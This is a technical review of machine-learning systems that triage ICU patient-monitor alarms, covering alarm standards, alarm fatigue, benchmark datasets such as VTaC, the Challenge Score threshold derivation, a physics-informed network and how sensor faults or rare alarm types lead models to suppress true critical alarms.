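# Robustness of AI clinical alarm triage and the detection of misprioritised critical alerts

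## How clinical alarms work and where AI ranks them

A clinical alarm is a sound, light or text message from a medical device that warns hospital staff of a danger to a patient or a fault in the equipment. Patient monitors, which track heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen at the bedside, raise far more alarms than nurses can answer, and most of those alarms are false or need no treatment. Researchers have responded with machine learning systems, called triage models, that sort the alarms before staff receive them. A triage model determines how urgent an alarm appears, who receives it, or whether it is sent at all.

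A triage model can reduce alarm noise on a ward but can also cause staff to miss an emergency. A critical alarm signals a real condition that can kill or injure the patient unless someone responds promptly. It is misprioritised when the model suppresses it, ranks it too low, sends it to the wrong place or delivers it too late. The same problem arises with heart monitors worn at home and with software that warns ward staff when a patient is getting worse.

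### From the sensor to the nurse

A patient in intensive care may have five electrodes on the torso that pick up the heart's electrical activity, which the monitor draws as an electrocardiogram (ECG) in seven views, or leads. Software in the monitor detects the sharp spike of each heartbeat, the QRS complex, and applies fixed rules to the rhythm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists the rules used by monitors in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Six or more consecutive beats from the heart's lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster, trigger an alarm for ventricular tachycardia (VT), a fast rhythm that is sometimes fatal. Five or six seconds without a QRS complex trigger an alarm for asystole, a heart at standstill. Other alarms depend on a single number and sound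 if the heart rate or oxygen saturation stays outside its limits for a few seconds.

The international alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, distinguishes between an alarm condition and an alarm signal. An alarm condition is a situation that the monitor has classed as dangerous or possibly dangerous. An alarm signal is the beep, light or text that announces it. According to the standard, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, a physiological alarm condition arises from a patient variable and a technical one from the equipment, such as a detached electrode. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that an alarm condition can exist while the patient's reading is medically normal, because the condition depends on the limit that someone set. Triage models change or remove the signal but leave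 the condition as it was.

The signal reaches staff in several places at once. For *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*, Mosch, Sümer and colleagues (2024) spent 102 hours shadowing nurses and physicians in a 21-bed German unit. Besides the bedside monitors, the unit had overview screens at the nurses' workstations outside the rooms, at the central desk, in the conference room and in the medication room. A nurse busy with one patient could call up another patient's readings on the nearest bedside screen. Nurses reacted first, and physicians relied on them to filter alarms. The unit had no set procedure for responding to an alarm, and staff described ad hoc reactions, which they considered a problem.

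Software can also forward an alarm to a phone or pager. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), an amendment to the alarm standard, divides this process into three functions: a source detects the alarm condition, an integrator distributes or redirects it, and a communicator produces the signal. It also defines two types of system. In a distributed alarm system, each element confirms that the alarm has reached the next one, and a failure triggers a technical alarm. A distributed information system doesn't guarantee delivery, so it may add detail about an alarm but should not be how a nurse first learns of it.

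### Priorities and actionable alarms

Every alarm condition has a priority. High priority requires an immediate response, so the nurse interrupts current work. Medium priority requires a prompt response, so the nurse re-plans current work. Low priority requires only awareness, and the nurse plans future work around it. The IEC requires high-priority sounds to convey more urgency than medium- or low-priority ones.

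Manufacturers assign priorities through risk analysis, based chiefly on how severe the harm would be and how quickly it would occur. But IEC does not assign a priority to any particular condition, and practice varies widely. On the UCSF monitors, the factory setting for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a run of beats from the lower chambers at 50 to 100 a minute, was a silent text message. UCSF had raised it to a two-beep warning. Drew and colleagues report that the hospital returned it to silent text after their study, since guidelines advise no treatment for it. A quality project elsewhere had given the same rhythm the highest priority, crisis level. A model that learns priorities from one hospital's settings may therefore learn that hospital's customs as well as medical knowledge.

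Whether an alarm's priority was right depends on what the patient needed. IEC defines an alarm condition as clinically actionable if a panel of experts would agree that staff must act within the time its priority implies to prevent harm. Acting includes assessing the patient or correcting a badly set alarm limit. False alarms and alarms about something the nurse already knows are never actionable. Under this definition, a low-priority alarm that needs a high-priority response is still actionable, although the standard classes its priority as improperly assigned. A simple count of actionable alarms will therefore include dangerously under-ranked alarms among the good ones.

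A true alarm is not necessarily actionable. An alarm is true if its stated condition was present when it sounded, so a heart rate of 131 triggers a true alarm when the limit is 130. Klopfenstein and colleagues define "actionable" more narrowly than the standard does. They count an alarm as actionable only if staff intervened to counteract a physiological decline, for instance by raising ventilator support or changing a drug dose, and they exclude checks on the patient and changes to alarm limits. Because definitions differ, percentages of "actionable" alarms from different studies are seldom comparable.

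### Alarm fatigue, and why monitors over-alarm

Alarm fatigue is a loss of responsiveness caused by hearing too many alarms. A nurse with alarm fatigue may not notice an alarm, or may respond late or not at all. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press reported in 2010. A monitored patient had several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and no one working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

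The UCSF study remains the historical baseline for how many alarms staff face. In March 2013, the monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 arrhythmia alarms of six types and found 88.8% false. That percentage needs cautious interpretation because a single patient with weak ECG signals supplied 45% of these alarms. The false-alarm rate also varied by type, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 87% for ventricular tachycardia and 97% for ventricular bradycardia.

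In a larger, more recent but less complete count, Klopfenstein and colleagues recorded 13,473,594 alarm starts among 7,163 intensive care patients at a Berlin university hospital between August 2019 and June 2021. Only one unit had complete logs, so the total is an undercount and gives no per-bed rate to compare with the 187. They also cite earlier work in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. A figure of 350 alarms per patient per day is still cited, for example by Ramachandran (2026) in *SigmaMedStat*. It probably comes from an old 12-day count at a single hospital, Johns Hopkins, which *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports as an average of 350 alerts per bed per day, with 771 in one unit.

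Manufacturers deliberately make monitors sensitive because, as Ramachandran notes, a missed emergency does more harm than a needless alarm. Designers therefore set fixed thresholds to catch nearly every emergency. Staff often add to the needless alarms by leaving default limits in place. One UCSF patient with a persistent irregular rhythm averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute against a limit of 130, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. The software also fails to use all the available data. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, a heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one of the seven leads. A patient brushing their teeth can also produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm.

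Longer delays may work for some alarms, but the UCSF data suggest that for VT they could alert staff too late. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true VT alarms. Only 25 episodes lasted ten seconds or more, so a ten-second delay would have removed 85% of these true but mostly harmless alarms. Twelve lasted thirty seconds or more. All twelve were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Drew and colleagues therefore thought a thirty-second delay too extreme, since every patient it singled out would already have been in cardiac arrest. Those twelve episodes made up roughly one in 320 of the 3,861 VT alarms, and a triage model has to find such rare alarms before they become obvious.

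Over-alarming also reduces safety. According to the IEC, false alarms are the leading reason staff disable alarm signals, and a disabled alarm cannot warn them of a real emergency.

### What a triage model can do, and how it can fail

A triage model usually sits where the integrator does, after detection and before the alarm sounds. It can suppress an alarm so that nobody receives it, re-rank it by changing its priority or its place in a queue, or defer it to a human reviewer if the evidence is unclear. It can also route the alarm to the patient's own nurse, a colleague, a physician or a central monitoring desk. An alarm that the model passes on as usual is called a retained alarm.

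A critical alarm can fail in four ways. One is that the model suppresses it. Suppose a restless patient goes into ventricular tachycardia (VT) while moving an arm. Movement noise covers most of the ECG leads, so the model classifies the whole recording as noise and no alarm sounds.

In a second room, the model does pass on a sustained VT but ranks it too low, as a single-beep advisory, the level UCSF used for runs of three to five beats. The nurse hears it and finishes changing a dressing first.

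An alarm can go to the wrong nurse even when the monitor has read the patient's heart correctly. For example, after a patient moves to another bed, a low-heart-rate alarm may go to the phone of the nurse who covers the old bed. Hospitals do lose track of patients in this way. Drew and colleagues could not rely on the patient numbers that staff had typed into the monitors, so they had to work out from transfer records who had been in which bed.

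Finally, an alarm can reach the right nurse at the right priority but too late. A model might hold an asystole alarm while it gathers another thirty seconds of signal, or defer it to a reviewer who has forty others waiting. By the time the nurse receives it, the patient's heart could have been stopped for minutes.

### Counting the errors

Studies of triage models mostly count one of these failures, suppression. They sort alarms by whether they were true or false and by whether the model retained or suppressed them. Ramachandran tested a model on 498 recorded alarms from a public competition dataset, using the last sixty seconds of signal before each alarm, with these results:

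| | Retained | Suppressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 93 | 65 | 158 |
| False alarms | 52 | 288 | 340 |
| Total | 145 | 353 | 498 |

Sensitivity, the share of true alarms that the model retains, is 93 / 158, or 59%. Positive predictive value, the share of retained alarms that are true, is 93 / 145, or 64%. Without the model, a nurse answering all 498 alarms would have found 32% of them true. With it, the nurse answers 71% fewer alarms and finds twice as large a share of them true. This would feel like a great improvement on the ward, but the model also discards 65 true alarms. Ramachandran judges the sensitivity too low for the model to work unsupervised.

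Two further ratios describe the loss and are easy to confuse. True-alarm loss is the share of all true alarms that the model suppressed, 65 / 158 or 41%. Unsafe-suppression risk is the share of suppressed alarms that were true, 65 / 353 or 18%. Unsafe-suppression risk depends heavily on how common true alarms are. At UCSF, only about 11% of the judged alarms were true. If the same model suppressed the same fractions of true and false alarms there, unsafe-suppression risk would fall to about 6% and positive predictive value to about 32%. A hospital told only that 94% of silenced alarms were false might be wrongly reassured, because the model would still suppress 41% of the true alarms.

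The table also does not separate critical alarms from true but harmless ones, so the 65 lost alarms could include many emergencies or few. An alarm still counts as retained if the model ranked it too low, misrouted it or delivered it late, so a model with 100% sensitivity could still misprioritise critical alarms often.

The two errors in the table also differ in how easily staff notice them. When the model retains a false alarm, a nurse walks over, finds the patient brushing their teeth and silences the monitor. Each visit takes attention, and enough of them lead to alarm fatigue, but the nurse knows at once that the alarm was false and can complain about it. A suppressed true alarm prompts no visit and no complaint. Nobody learns that anything happened if the patient recovers, and a death may look like a consequence of the illness. If someone has kept the recorded signals, experts can sometimes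 determine later whether an alarm was true, as they did for VTaC, a public collection of VT alarms. The central station at the Berlin hospital kept its alarm logs for 90 days, and Klopfenstein and colleagues had to copy them regularly to a USB stick.

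## How a model scores an alarm and decides to suppress it

Ramachandran's model suppressed 41% of the true alarms in its test. In most triage models, the share of true alarms lost depends partly on a threshold that people choose. The model calculates a probability, p, that an alarm is true and suppresses the alarm if p is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold lets through more true alarms but also more false ones. How well p separates true alarms from false ones depends on the signals and the training data. Where to put the threshold also depends on how many needless trips to a bedside a hospital would accept to avoid missing one emergency, so two hospitals could agree on every p and still choose different thresholds.

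### From ten seconds of signal to a probability

Most current work on VT alarms follows a protocol from *VTaC* (Lehman, Moody and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced the dataset of that name. When the monitor raises an alarm, the model reads the ten seconds of signal before it. This window is based on a US standard for heart monitors, ANSI/AAMI EC13, which requires an alarm within ten seconds of the start of the arrhythmia. The event that triggered the alarm should therefore lie inside the window (Wu, Deep and colleagues, 2026, *SL-S4Wave*). The monitor already has those ten seconds in memory, so the model doesn't need to delay the alarm to collect them.

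The input has four channels: two ECG leads, the pressure from an arterial line, and a light sensor, usually clipped to a finger, whose reading rises and falls with each pulse. Each channel supplies 250 readings a second for 10 seconds, or 2,500 numbers. About 91% of VTaC alarms include the light sensor, but only 36% include arterial pressure. Lehman and colleagues fill a missing channel with zeros.

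Filters then remove much of the signal that does not come from the heart. On the ECG, one filter removes drift slower than one cycle a second, another removes noise faster than 30 cycles a second, and a third removes mains hum. For the light sensor, the filters keep roughly 0.5 to 5 cycles a second, or 30 to 300 pulses a minute. The last step rescales each channel by subtracting its mean over the window and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes signals from different monitors comparable but discards absolute levels. A pressure wave that swings between 120 and 80 then looks the same as one of the same shape that swings between 60 and 40, so the model has to judge by shape and rhythm.

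A model can get from the cleaned signals to p in two ways. In the older one, engineers decide what to measure. In *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues (2019) calculated features such as the longest gap between heartbeats, along with signal quality indices that help tell a heartbeat from noise. They passed these to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. For VT, the most useful feature was how closely successive beats resembled one another.

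A neural network learns which features of the signal to measure. In a convolutional network, the most common kind for this task, short filters slide along the signal and respond to particular shapes, and later layers combine the responses. The final layer produces a number z, which the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts to a value between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that grows as p moves away from the experts' label. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for a true alarm and −log(1 − p) for a false one. Its average is lowest when p equals the actual share of true alarms among similar signals, so p can serve as a probability, although in trained networks it often differs from that share.

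With a single threshold, a system suppresses alarms whose p falls below it and retains the rest. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, use two thresholds. Their system suppresses alarms below the lower threshold, retains those above the upper one and defers those in between for review. The lower threshold has a statistical guarantee.

### Pressure checks and the PhysioNet challenge

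Early systems compared the ECG with the arterial line. If the ECG shows asystole (no heartbeat) while the arterial pressure pulses normally, the ECG is probably wrong. In 2008 Anton Aboukhalil and colleagues built an algorithm on this principle. According to Au-Yeung and colleagues, it suppressed 59.7% of false alarms and no true alarms for most rhythms, but it also suppressed 9.4% of true VT alarms. A heart in VT can still produce a pulse, so a pulse is weaker evidence against VT than against asystole. A later system by Li and colleagues, using up to 114 features, suppressed no true alarms. It suppressed 86.4% of false asystole alarms but only 19.7% of false VT alarms.

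In 2015 PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings, ran a competition on the problem with the conference Computing in Cardiology. PhysioNet supplied 1,250 alarms, covering five rhythms, from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. The monitors came from three large manufacturers. Entrants could train on 750 of the alarms, and the organisers kept the other 500 hidden for testing. The table gives the definitions the experts used for labelling and the results Au-Yeung and colleagues later obtained on the hidden alarms.

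| Rhythm | Definition of a true alarm | True alarms retained | False alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No QRS complex for at least 4 seconds | 94% | 93% |
| Extreme bradycardia | Below 40 beats a minute for 5 beats in a row | 97% | 62% |
| Extreme tachycardia | Above 140 beats a minute for 17 beats in a row | 100% | 100% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 5 or more ventricular beats, faster than 100 a minute | 88% | 86% |
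| Ventricular flutter or fibrillation | Fibrillating, fluttering or oscillating wave for at least 4 seconds | 100% | 92% |

VT had the lowest sensitivity. The perfect sensitivity for fibrillation means little because the data included only six true alarms of that type. The bradycardia figures also need caution. Au-Yeung and colleagues' method first retained only 74% of those alarms, and they changed it after seeing the result on the hidden set. Their overall score then rose from 79.89 to 83.08, but the higher score does not come from a clean test on unseen data.

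The organisers ranked entries by what is now called the Challenge Score:

Score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP counts true alarms retained, TN false alarms suppressed, FP false alarms retained and FN true alarms suppressed. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, by the organisers Clifford, Silva and colleagues, lists the winners of the real-time event, in which entrants could use only data from before the alarm. Filip Plesinger and colleagues won the event with a score of 81.39, using rules and simple statistics. According to the review *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, winning entries suppressed 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones.

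### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that retaining a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and suppressing a true alarm carries a penalty of 5. If p is the probability that an alarm is true, retaining it has an expected penalty of 1 − p and suppressing it has an expected penalty of 5p. Suppression has the lower expected penalty when 5p < 1 − p, which means when p < 1/6. A model should therefore retain an alarm that is 80% likely to be false, because p is then 0.2.

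The Challenge Score leads to a slightly higher threshold because it is a ratio. Suppressing a true alarm, when the model could have retained it, takes one from the top of the fraction and adds four to the bottom. Retaining a false alarm takes one from the top and leaves the bottom alone. If the score is S, written as a fraction, adding four to the bottom does as much damage as taking 4S from the top. A suppressed true alarm therefore costs 1 + 4S, against 1 for a retained false alarm. The model should retain the alarm when p(1 + 4S) ≥ 1 − p, which rearranges to:

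p ≥ 1 / (2 + 4S)

Here S is the best score the model can reach with any threshold. At S = 0.85, the threshold is 1/5.4, or about 0.185, and one missed alarm weighs as much as 4.4 false alarms. This weight reaches five only at a perfect score, where the threshold is 1/6. For a weak model with a best score of 0.45, the threshold rises to 0.26 and the weight drops to 2.8. The score therefore gives missed alarms less weight when the model is worse, which is hard to defend on clinical grounds.

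Both formulas assume that p is accurate. It often isn't, so researchers usually try many thresholds on a validation set, a batch of alarms kept apart from training, and apply the one with the highest score unchanged to the test set. The thresholds Syed and Yasaei chose this way averaged 0.115, whereas the formula gives 0.188 for their score of 0.833. Either their network's p was too low for borderline alarms, or the thresholds were low by chance, which could happen because the validation set has only 141 true alarms and few of them lie near the boundary.

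The number 5 came from the organisers of the 2015 competition, and the VTaC studies adopted it. Au-Yeung and colleagues agree that a missed alarm is worse than a false one, but say that finding the real ratio would take a lengthy analysis of the risk to patients and of how false alarms dull staff responses, which they did not attempt. Using a single ratio assumes that all true alarms matter equally and that the hundredth false alarm of a shift matters as much as the first.

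The UCSF data on VT show how much the first assumption matters. Only 12 of the 168 true alarms there marked life-threatening episodes. If losing any of the other 156 would have done no harm, an average penalty of 5 per lost true alarm is equivalent to 70 per lost life-threatening one, which might be reasonable or far too low. A hospital that would accept 100 false alarms to avoid losing a true one should suppress only when p is below 1/101, or about 0.01. A model tuned to the Challenge Score would suppress alarms much too readily for that hospital.

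### A network trained on the physics of blood pressure

*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) describes the network with the highest ten-second score among the studies compared here. The network's core is convolutional, and its first filters cover 0.06, 0.2 or 0.8 seconds of signal. The longest spans a whole heartbeat at 75 beats a minute. During training, the team added noise and slow drift to the recordings, blanked channels, and shifted or resized the signals to imitate faults that occur in intensive care.

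The loss puts extra weight on missed alarms. It is −w(1 − p)² log p for a true alarm and −p² log(1 − p) for a false alarm. The squared terms shrink the loss on alarms that the network already classifies well, so training concentrates on the hard ones. A true alarm with a p of 0.1 contributes about 1,770 times as much to the loss as one with a p of 0.9, compared with 22 times under plain cross-entropy. The team included the false-negative weight, w, because of the fivefold penalty in the Challenge Score, but tuned its value on the validation set.

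With such a weight, p no longer equals the probability that an alarm is true. In plain cross-entropy with w = 5, an alarm whose real chance of being true is 1/6 gets a p of 1/2. Applying a threshold of 1/6 to this p would count the penalty for a missed alarm twice. The squared terms distort p further, so the threshold has to be chosen on validation data, as it was here. The best weight in training can also differ from the one in the score. In the random forests of Au-Yeung and colleagues, weights between 1 and 1.4 for a missed alarm gave the highest scores, even though the score uses a weight of 5.

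The physics enters through a second task. From the same internal features that it uses to classify the alarm, the network must also reproduce the patient's arterial pressure wave. It can do this only by way of the Windkessel model, an old description of the arteries as an elastic chamber. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the chamber faster than it can drain, so the walls stretch, and between beats they recoil and keep the blood moving. In symbols:

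C × dP/dt = Q − P/R

P is the pressure in the chamber, Q is the flow from the heart, R is the resistance of the small vessels through which the blood drains, and C is the compliance (how easily the walls stretch). Between beats, Q is zero and the pressure decays exponentially, more slowly if R × C is large. The three-element version used here adds a second resistance at the entrance to the arteries, which contributes pressure only while blood is flowing in.

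The network supplies six numbers: the heart rate, the fraction of each beat during which the heart ejects blood, the strength of the ejection, the two resistances and the compliance. A simulator models the inflow as half a sine wave during ejection and zero for the rest of the beat. It solves the equation step by step and compares the resulting wave with the one from the arterial line. The squared difference, multiplied by a weight, is added to the loss. For the light sensor, a small conventional network replaces the simulator and uses no physics.

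When an electrode rubs against the sheet, a patient whose heart is beating normally at 80 a minute can have an ECG with wide, rapid swings that resemble VT at 180. The arterial line still shows 80 pulses a minute, because the artefact is electrical and moves no blood. If the network's features describe a heart beating at 180, the simulator produces 180 pulses a minute, whatever the resistance or compliance. The mismatch with the arterial line raises the loss, and training pushes the features towards what the heart was really doing. In genuine VT the same beats produce both signals, so the conflict is smaller.

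This is the intended mechanism, but the evidence for it is mixed. The error in the simulated pressure fell by only 2 to 3% over training. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the Windkessel model. The simulator's assumption of one heart rate for all ten seconds may also contribute, since VT often begins partway through.

Most of the improvement on damaged recordings came from adding a second task, reproducing the pulse signals, although the paper describes the physics as the main source. The network scored 81.71 without the second task, 84.16 when a conventional network reproduced the signals, and 85.08 when the Windkessel model did. The physics therefore added 0.92 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.65 between training runs. The benefit of the whole design was clearer when labels were scarce. With 5% of the training labels, it scored 64.74,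 against 57.12 for the network without a second task.

After training, the team removes the Windkessel part. At the bedside, the network classifies an alarm in 4 milliseconds or less, without explicitly checking the ECG against the pressure. It still takes the pulse channels as input and loses accuracy when those sensors fail.

### What the scores mean in missed alarms

The official VTaC test set has 482 alarms, 137 true and 345 false. The table converts the published rates under the ten-second protocol into numbers of alarms. These numbers are rounded because most of the rates are averages over several training runs.

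| Model | Score | Sensitivity | True alarms missed (of 137) | False alarms retained (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the 2015 winner, tested by Lehman and colleagues | 67.32 | 0.942 | 8 | 128 |
| 2023 baseline, a convolutional network by Lehman and colleagues | 80.08 | 0.920 | 11 | 50 |
| Wu and colleagues | 83.25 | 0.940 | 8 | 45 |
| Syed and Yasaei | 83.33 | 0.971 | 4 | 63 |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | 85.08 | 0.958 | 6 | 46 |

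The physics-informed network missed 6 true alarms, compared with 11 for the 2023 baseline, and let through slightly fewer false ones. However, a higher Challenge Score does not always mean fewer missed true alarms. Syed and Yasaei's network missed the fewest but scored second, because it let through 17 more false alarms than the physics-informed network. The 2015 rules scored by far the lowest, yet they missed fewer true alarms than the 2023 baseline, whose 13-point lead over them came entirely from suppressing more false alarms. A hospital that chose a model by its Challenge Score alone could therefore miss more true alarms than before.

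The rules' scores also show how hard VT is. Their winning score in the 2015 competition was 81.39 across five rhythms. When Wu and colleagues ran them on VT alarms from the public part of the competition's data, the rules scored 67.81, almost the same as on VTaC.

The small number of test recordings limits what these comparisons can prove. Near the top of the table, one more missed alarm lowers the score by about 0.9 points and one more retained false alarm by 0.2. Syed and Yasaei resampled the test recordings and found a 95% interval of 78.5 to 86.8 for their score of 83.33. The scores of both the 2023 baseline and the physics-informed network fall within that interval. Comparing which alarms each model missed would be a stronger test, but the baseline's individual predictions are not available. The studies also average their scores differently. Lehman and colleagues trained each network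 ten times and averaged the five runs that did best on the validation set, while Syed and Yasaei trained theirs three times and averaged all three.

### Longer windows and data from after the alarm

A model can use more of the signal from before an alarm without delaying its decision. The network of Wu and colleagues uses filters as long as the whole input. It was first trained without labels on VTaC recordings, learning to match each segment with a cleaned copy of itself and with a neighbouring segment. Its score rose from 83.25 to 86.06 when it was given thirty seconds of signal before the alarm instead of ten. That is higher than the physics-informed network's score, but the longer window falls outside the standard protocol. With the same extra signal, a conventional convolutional network's score fell from 80.83 to 69.66.

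A model can use data from after the alarm only by waiting or by revising an alarm that has already sounded. In the retrospective event of the 2015 challenge, entrants had thirty more seconds of data, which could show whether the rhythm continued. The loss of true alarms fell from 8% to 1%, while the share of false alarms suppressed fell only from 88% to 80%. But Drew and colleagues thought a thirty-second delay too extreme for VT, and a shorter wait may help little. When Lehman and colleagues added five seconds of data from after the alarm, most of their models hardly improved, and the score of their best one fell from 80.08 to 75.84.

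Farayola, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings*, used VTaC's full six-minute recordings, which run for a minute past the alarm. They report an AUC of up to 0.973, compared with 0.961 for the physics-informed network, but the extra minute makes the two figures hard to compare. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true alarm gets a higher p than a randomly chosen false one. It does not depend on a threshold, so it does not show how many true alarms would be missed.

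The same study's reported sensitivity is also doubtful. At a threshold of 0.5, one of its networks reportedly caught 93% of true alarms, and 94% of the alarms it labelled true were true. The corresponding figures for false alarms are 85% and 83%. These four figures can all be right only if about 70% of the test alarms were true, but in VTaC only 29% are. The figures fit VTaC closely if the two classes were swapped in the report. In that case the network's sensitivity was 85%, and it would miss about 21 alarms in a test set with 137 true alarms.

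## Why a critical alarm can look unimportant to the model

Lowering the suppression threshold prevents a true alarm from being silenced only if its p is just below the original threshold. Ramachandran's network misclassified 117 of its 498 alarms, 85 of them with more than 80% confidence. It gave one true asystole alarm a 99.35% chance of being false, so p was 0.0065, and even a very cautious threshold of 0.01 would have silenced it. Such errors arise from the signals and the training data, before the threshold is applied.

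### Artefacts and rhythms that look like VT

A loose electrode, a restless patient or an electrosurgical tool can produce wide, fast waves on the ECG, which Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from VT on a single lead. Some real rhythms also resemble VT. If one branch of the heart's conduction system is blocked, a fast rhythm from the upper chambers spreads slowly through the lower ones and produces similar wide beats. A pacemaker that drives the lower chambers can also produce them.

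Because of this overlap, a model can suppress true alarms even when its probabilities are exactly right. Suppose 100 alarms look the same on every channel the model receives, and ten of them are true. The correct p for all 100 is 0.1. With a threshold of 1/6, the model suppresses the whole group, including the ten real arrhythmias. Training on more alarms of this kind would leave p at 0.1. Only a signal that differs between the ten true alarms and the ninety false ones could separate them.

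Ramachandran's tests give some idea of how much extra signals help. The network's AUC was 0.706 with one ECG lead, 0.783 with two, and 0.791 when the finger light sensor and a breathing signal were added. The last gain is smaller than the variation between test rounds, so most of the measurable benefit came from the second lead. That fits the UCSF finding that a heartbeat was usually visible in another lead during a false asystole alarm.

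Published scores probably understate the problem. Syed and Yasaei note that VTaC leaves out alarms whose labels the experts found uncertain or rejected. Models are therefore neither trained nor tested on the most ambiguous recordings, which monitors on a ward will still produce.

### Failed sensors

A pulse signal can reveal an ECG artefact, but pulse sensors can also fail. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues removed the pulse signals from their physics-informed network's input in one test and replaced them with random noise in another. The table shows the change in Challenge Score, based on a single training run.

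| Signal affected | Missing | Replaced with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial line | −1.33 | −4.98 |
| Finger light sensor | −4.85 | −6.42 |
| Both | −5.18 | −10.15 |

Noise did more damage than a missing channel because nothing in the input identified it as noise. The network receives each signal with a marker that is one if the channel is present and zero if it is missing. The training data included missing channels, because most VTaC alarms have no arterial line and the team also blanked channels at random. When the marker was zero, the network could rely on the ECG. In the noise test the marker stayed at one, so the network processed the noise as if it were a pulse.

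Suppose a patient is in VT and their finger clip has slipped onto the sheet. The clip still sends a faint, irregular signal, and rescaling makes this noise as large as a healthy pulse wave. The noise doesn't match the fast, regular beats on the ECG, so the true alarm may look false and get a low p. An unplugged clip would not cause this mismatch.

Noise can also cause the opposite error, by hiding a normal pulse that would have shown the alarm to be false. The score combines both errors, so on a test set of VTaC's size, a loss of 6.42 points could mean about eight more missed true alarms or about 32 more retained false ones.

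The loss from a missing arterial line is small partly because few patients have one. If 36% of the test alarms had an arterial signal, as in VTaC overall, and noise replaced only signals that existed, the entire 4.98-point loss came from those alarms. For a patient with an arterial line, a corrupted arterial signal could then do more harm than a corrupted finger sensor signal.

*Machine learning applied to multi-sensor information to reduce false alarm rate* (2020) reports more encouraging results for missing data. A random forest detected seven alarm scenarios from readings such as heart rate and blood pressure. With one to three readings removed, its sensitivity and specificity still added up to at least 1.94 out of 2, compared with 1.54 to 1.8 for fixed rules missing the same readings. However, the correct answers came from the full set of rules, so the forest only had to reproduce a known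 formula. The study also tested only missing readings, not corrupted ones.

One possible safeguard is to suppress an alarm only if its signals look trustworthy. Syed and Yasaei gave their network a second output that estimates how complete and clean the signals are. This output did detect faults, as slow drift in the ECG lowered the estimate by 0.317 while moving p by only 0.003. But requiring a high estimate before suppressing an alarm brought no benefit. In 17 of 18 comparisons on recordings with added faults, p alone did as well or better. Syed and Yasaei suggest that the output may have learned to recognise the artificial faults used in training, which may differ from the conditions that make p wrong.

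### Weak groups behind a good average

Syed and Yasaei chose their thresholds to keep unsafe-suppression risk, the share of suppressed alarms that were true, below 5%. When all channels were present, 180 of 6,133 suppressed alarms were true (2.9%). When neither a finger sensor nor an arterial line gave a usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 were true (7.5%). The combined risk was still only 3.1% because 97% of the suppressed alarms came from the first group.

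A silenced alarm was therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be real if the patient had no working pulse sensor. This could happen even if real alarms were equally likely to be silenced in both groups. Suppose a model silences 5% of real alarms and 65% of false ones, whether or not the patient has a working sensor. If 28% of alarms are real among patients with a working sensor and 51% among those without, the unsafe-suppression risks are 2.9% and 7.4%, almost exactly the observed gap.

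The share of true alarms the model lost in each group depends on how many of the group's alarms were true. The group without a pulse channel accounted for 909 of the 15,111 test results. If 29% of these were true, as in VTaC overall, the model lost about 6% of the group's true alarms, against 4.5% in the group with all channels. If half were true, it lost about 3.5%, which would make this the safer group. The model suppressed only 23% of the alarms without a pulse channel, compared with 44% of those with all channels, possibly because more of them were true or because the evidence against them was weaker.

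The 16 lost alarms could be as few as seven different ones, because Syed and Yasaei trained the network from three random starting points and tested every alarm each time. The risk exceeded 5% in two of the three repetitions. In the worst, it was 9.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 18.1%. The gap had the same direction in all three repetitions, and again when the limit was 10%, so it is worth investigating, but its size is uncertain.

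Other weak groups may exist that nobody can find with the public release of VTaC, because it doesn't identify the hospital, the monitor's manufacturer or the patient. Syed and Yasaei could therefore compare groups only by which channels were present.

### Rare emergencies

A model has little chance to learn to recognise an emergency that is rare in its training data. The table breaks down Ramachandran's results by alarm type. The last column, calculated from the counts, gives the accuracy of a fixed rule that treats every alarm of that type the same way. The paper calls the largest group "ventricular flutter", but it is probably VT, which the paper lists among its five alarm types but omits from its results.

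| Alarm type | Alarms | True | AUC | Accuracy | Accuracy of a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably VT | 263 | 60 | 0.820 | 79.5% | 77.2% (suppress all) |
| Asystole | 85 | 12 | 0.722 | 76.5% | 85.9% (suppress all) |
| Tachycardia | 62 | 56 | 0.750 | 71.0% | 90.3% (retain all) |
| Bradycardia | 56 | 25 | 0.810 | 69.6% | 55.4% (suppress all) |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 32 | 5 | 0.733 | 75.0% | 84.4% (suppress all) |

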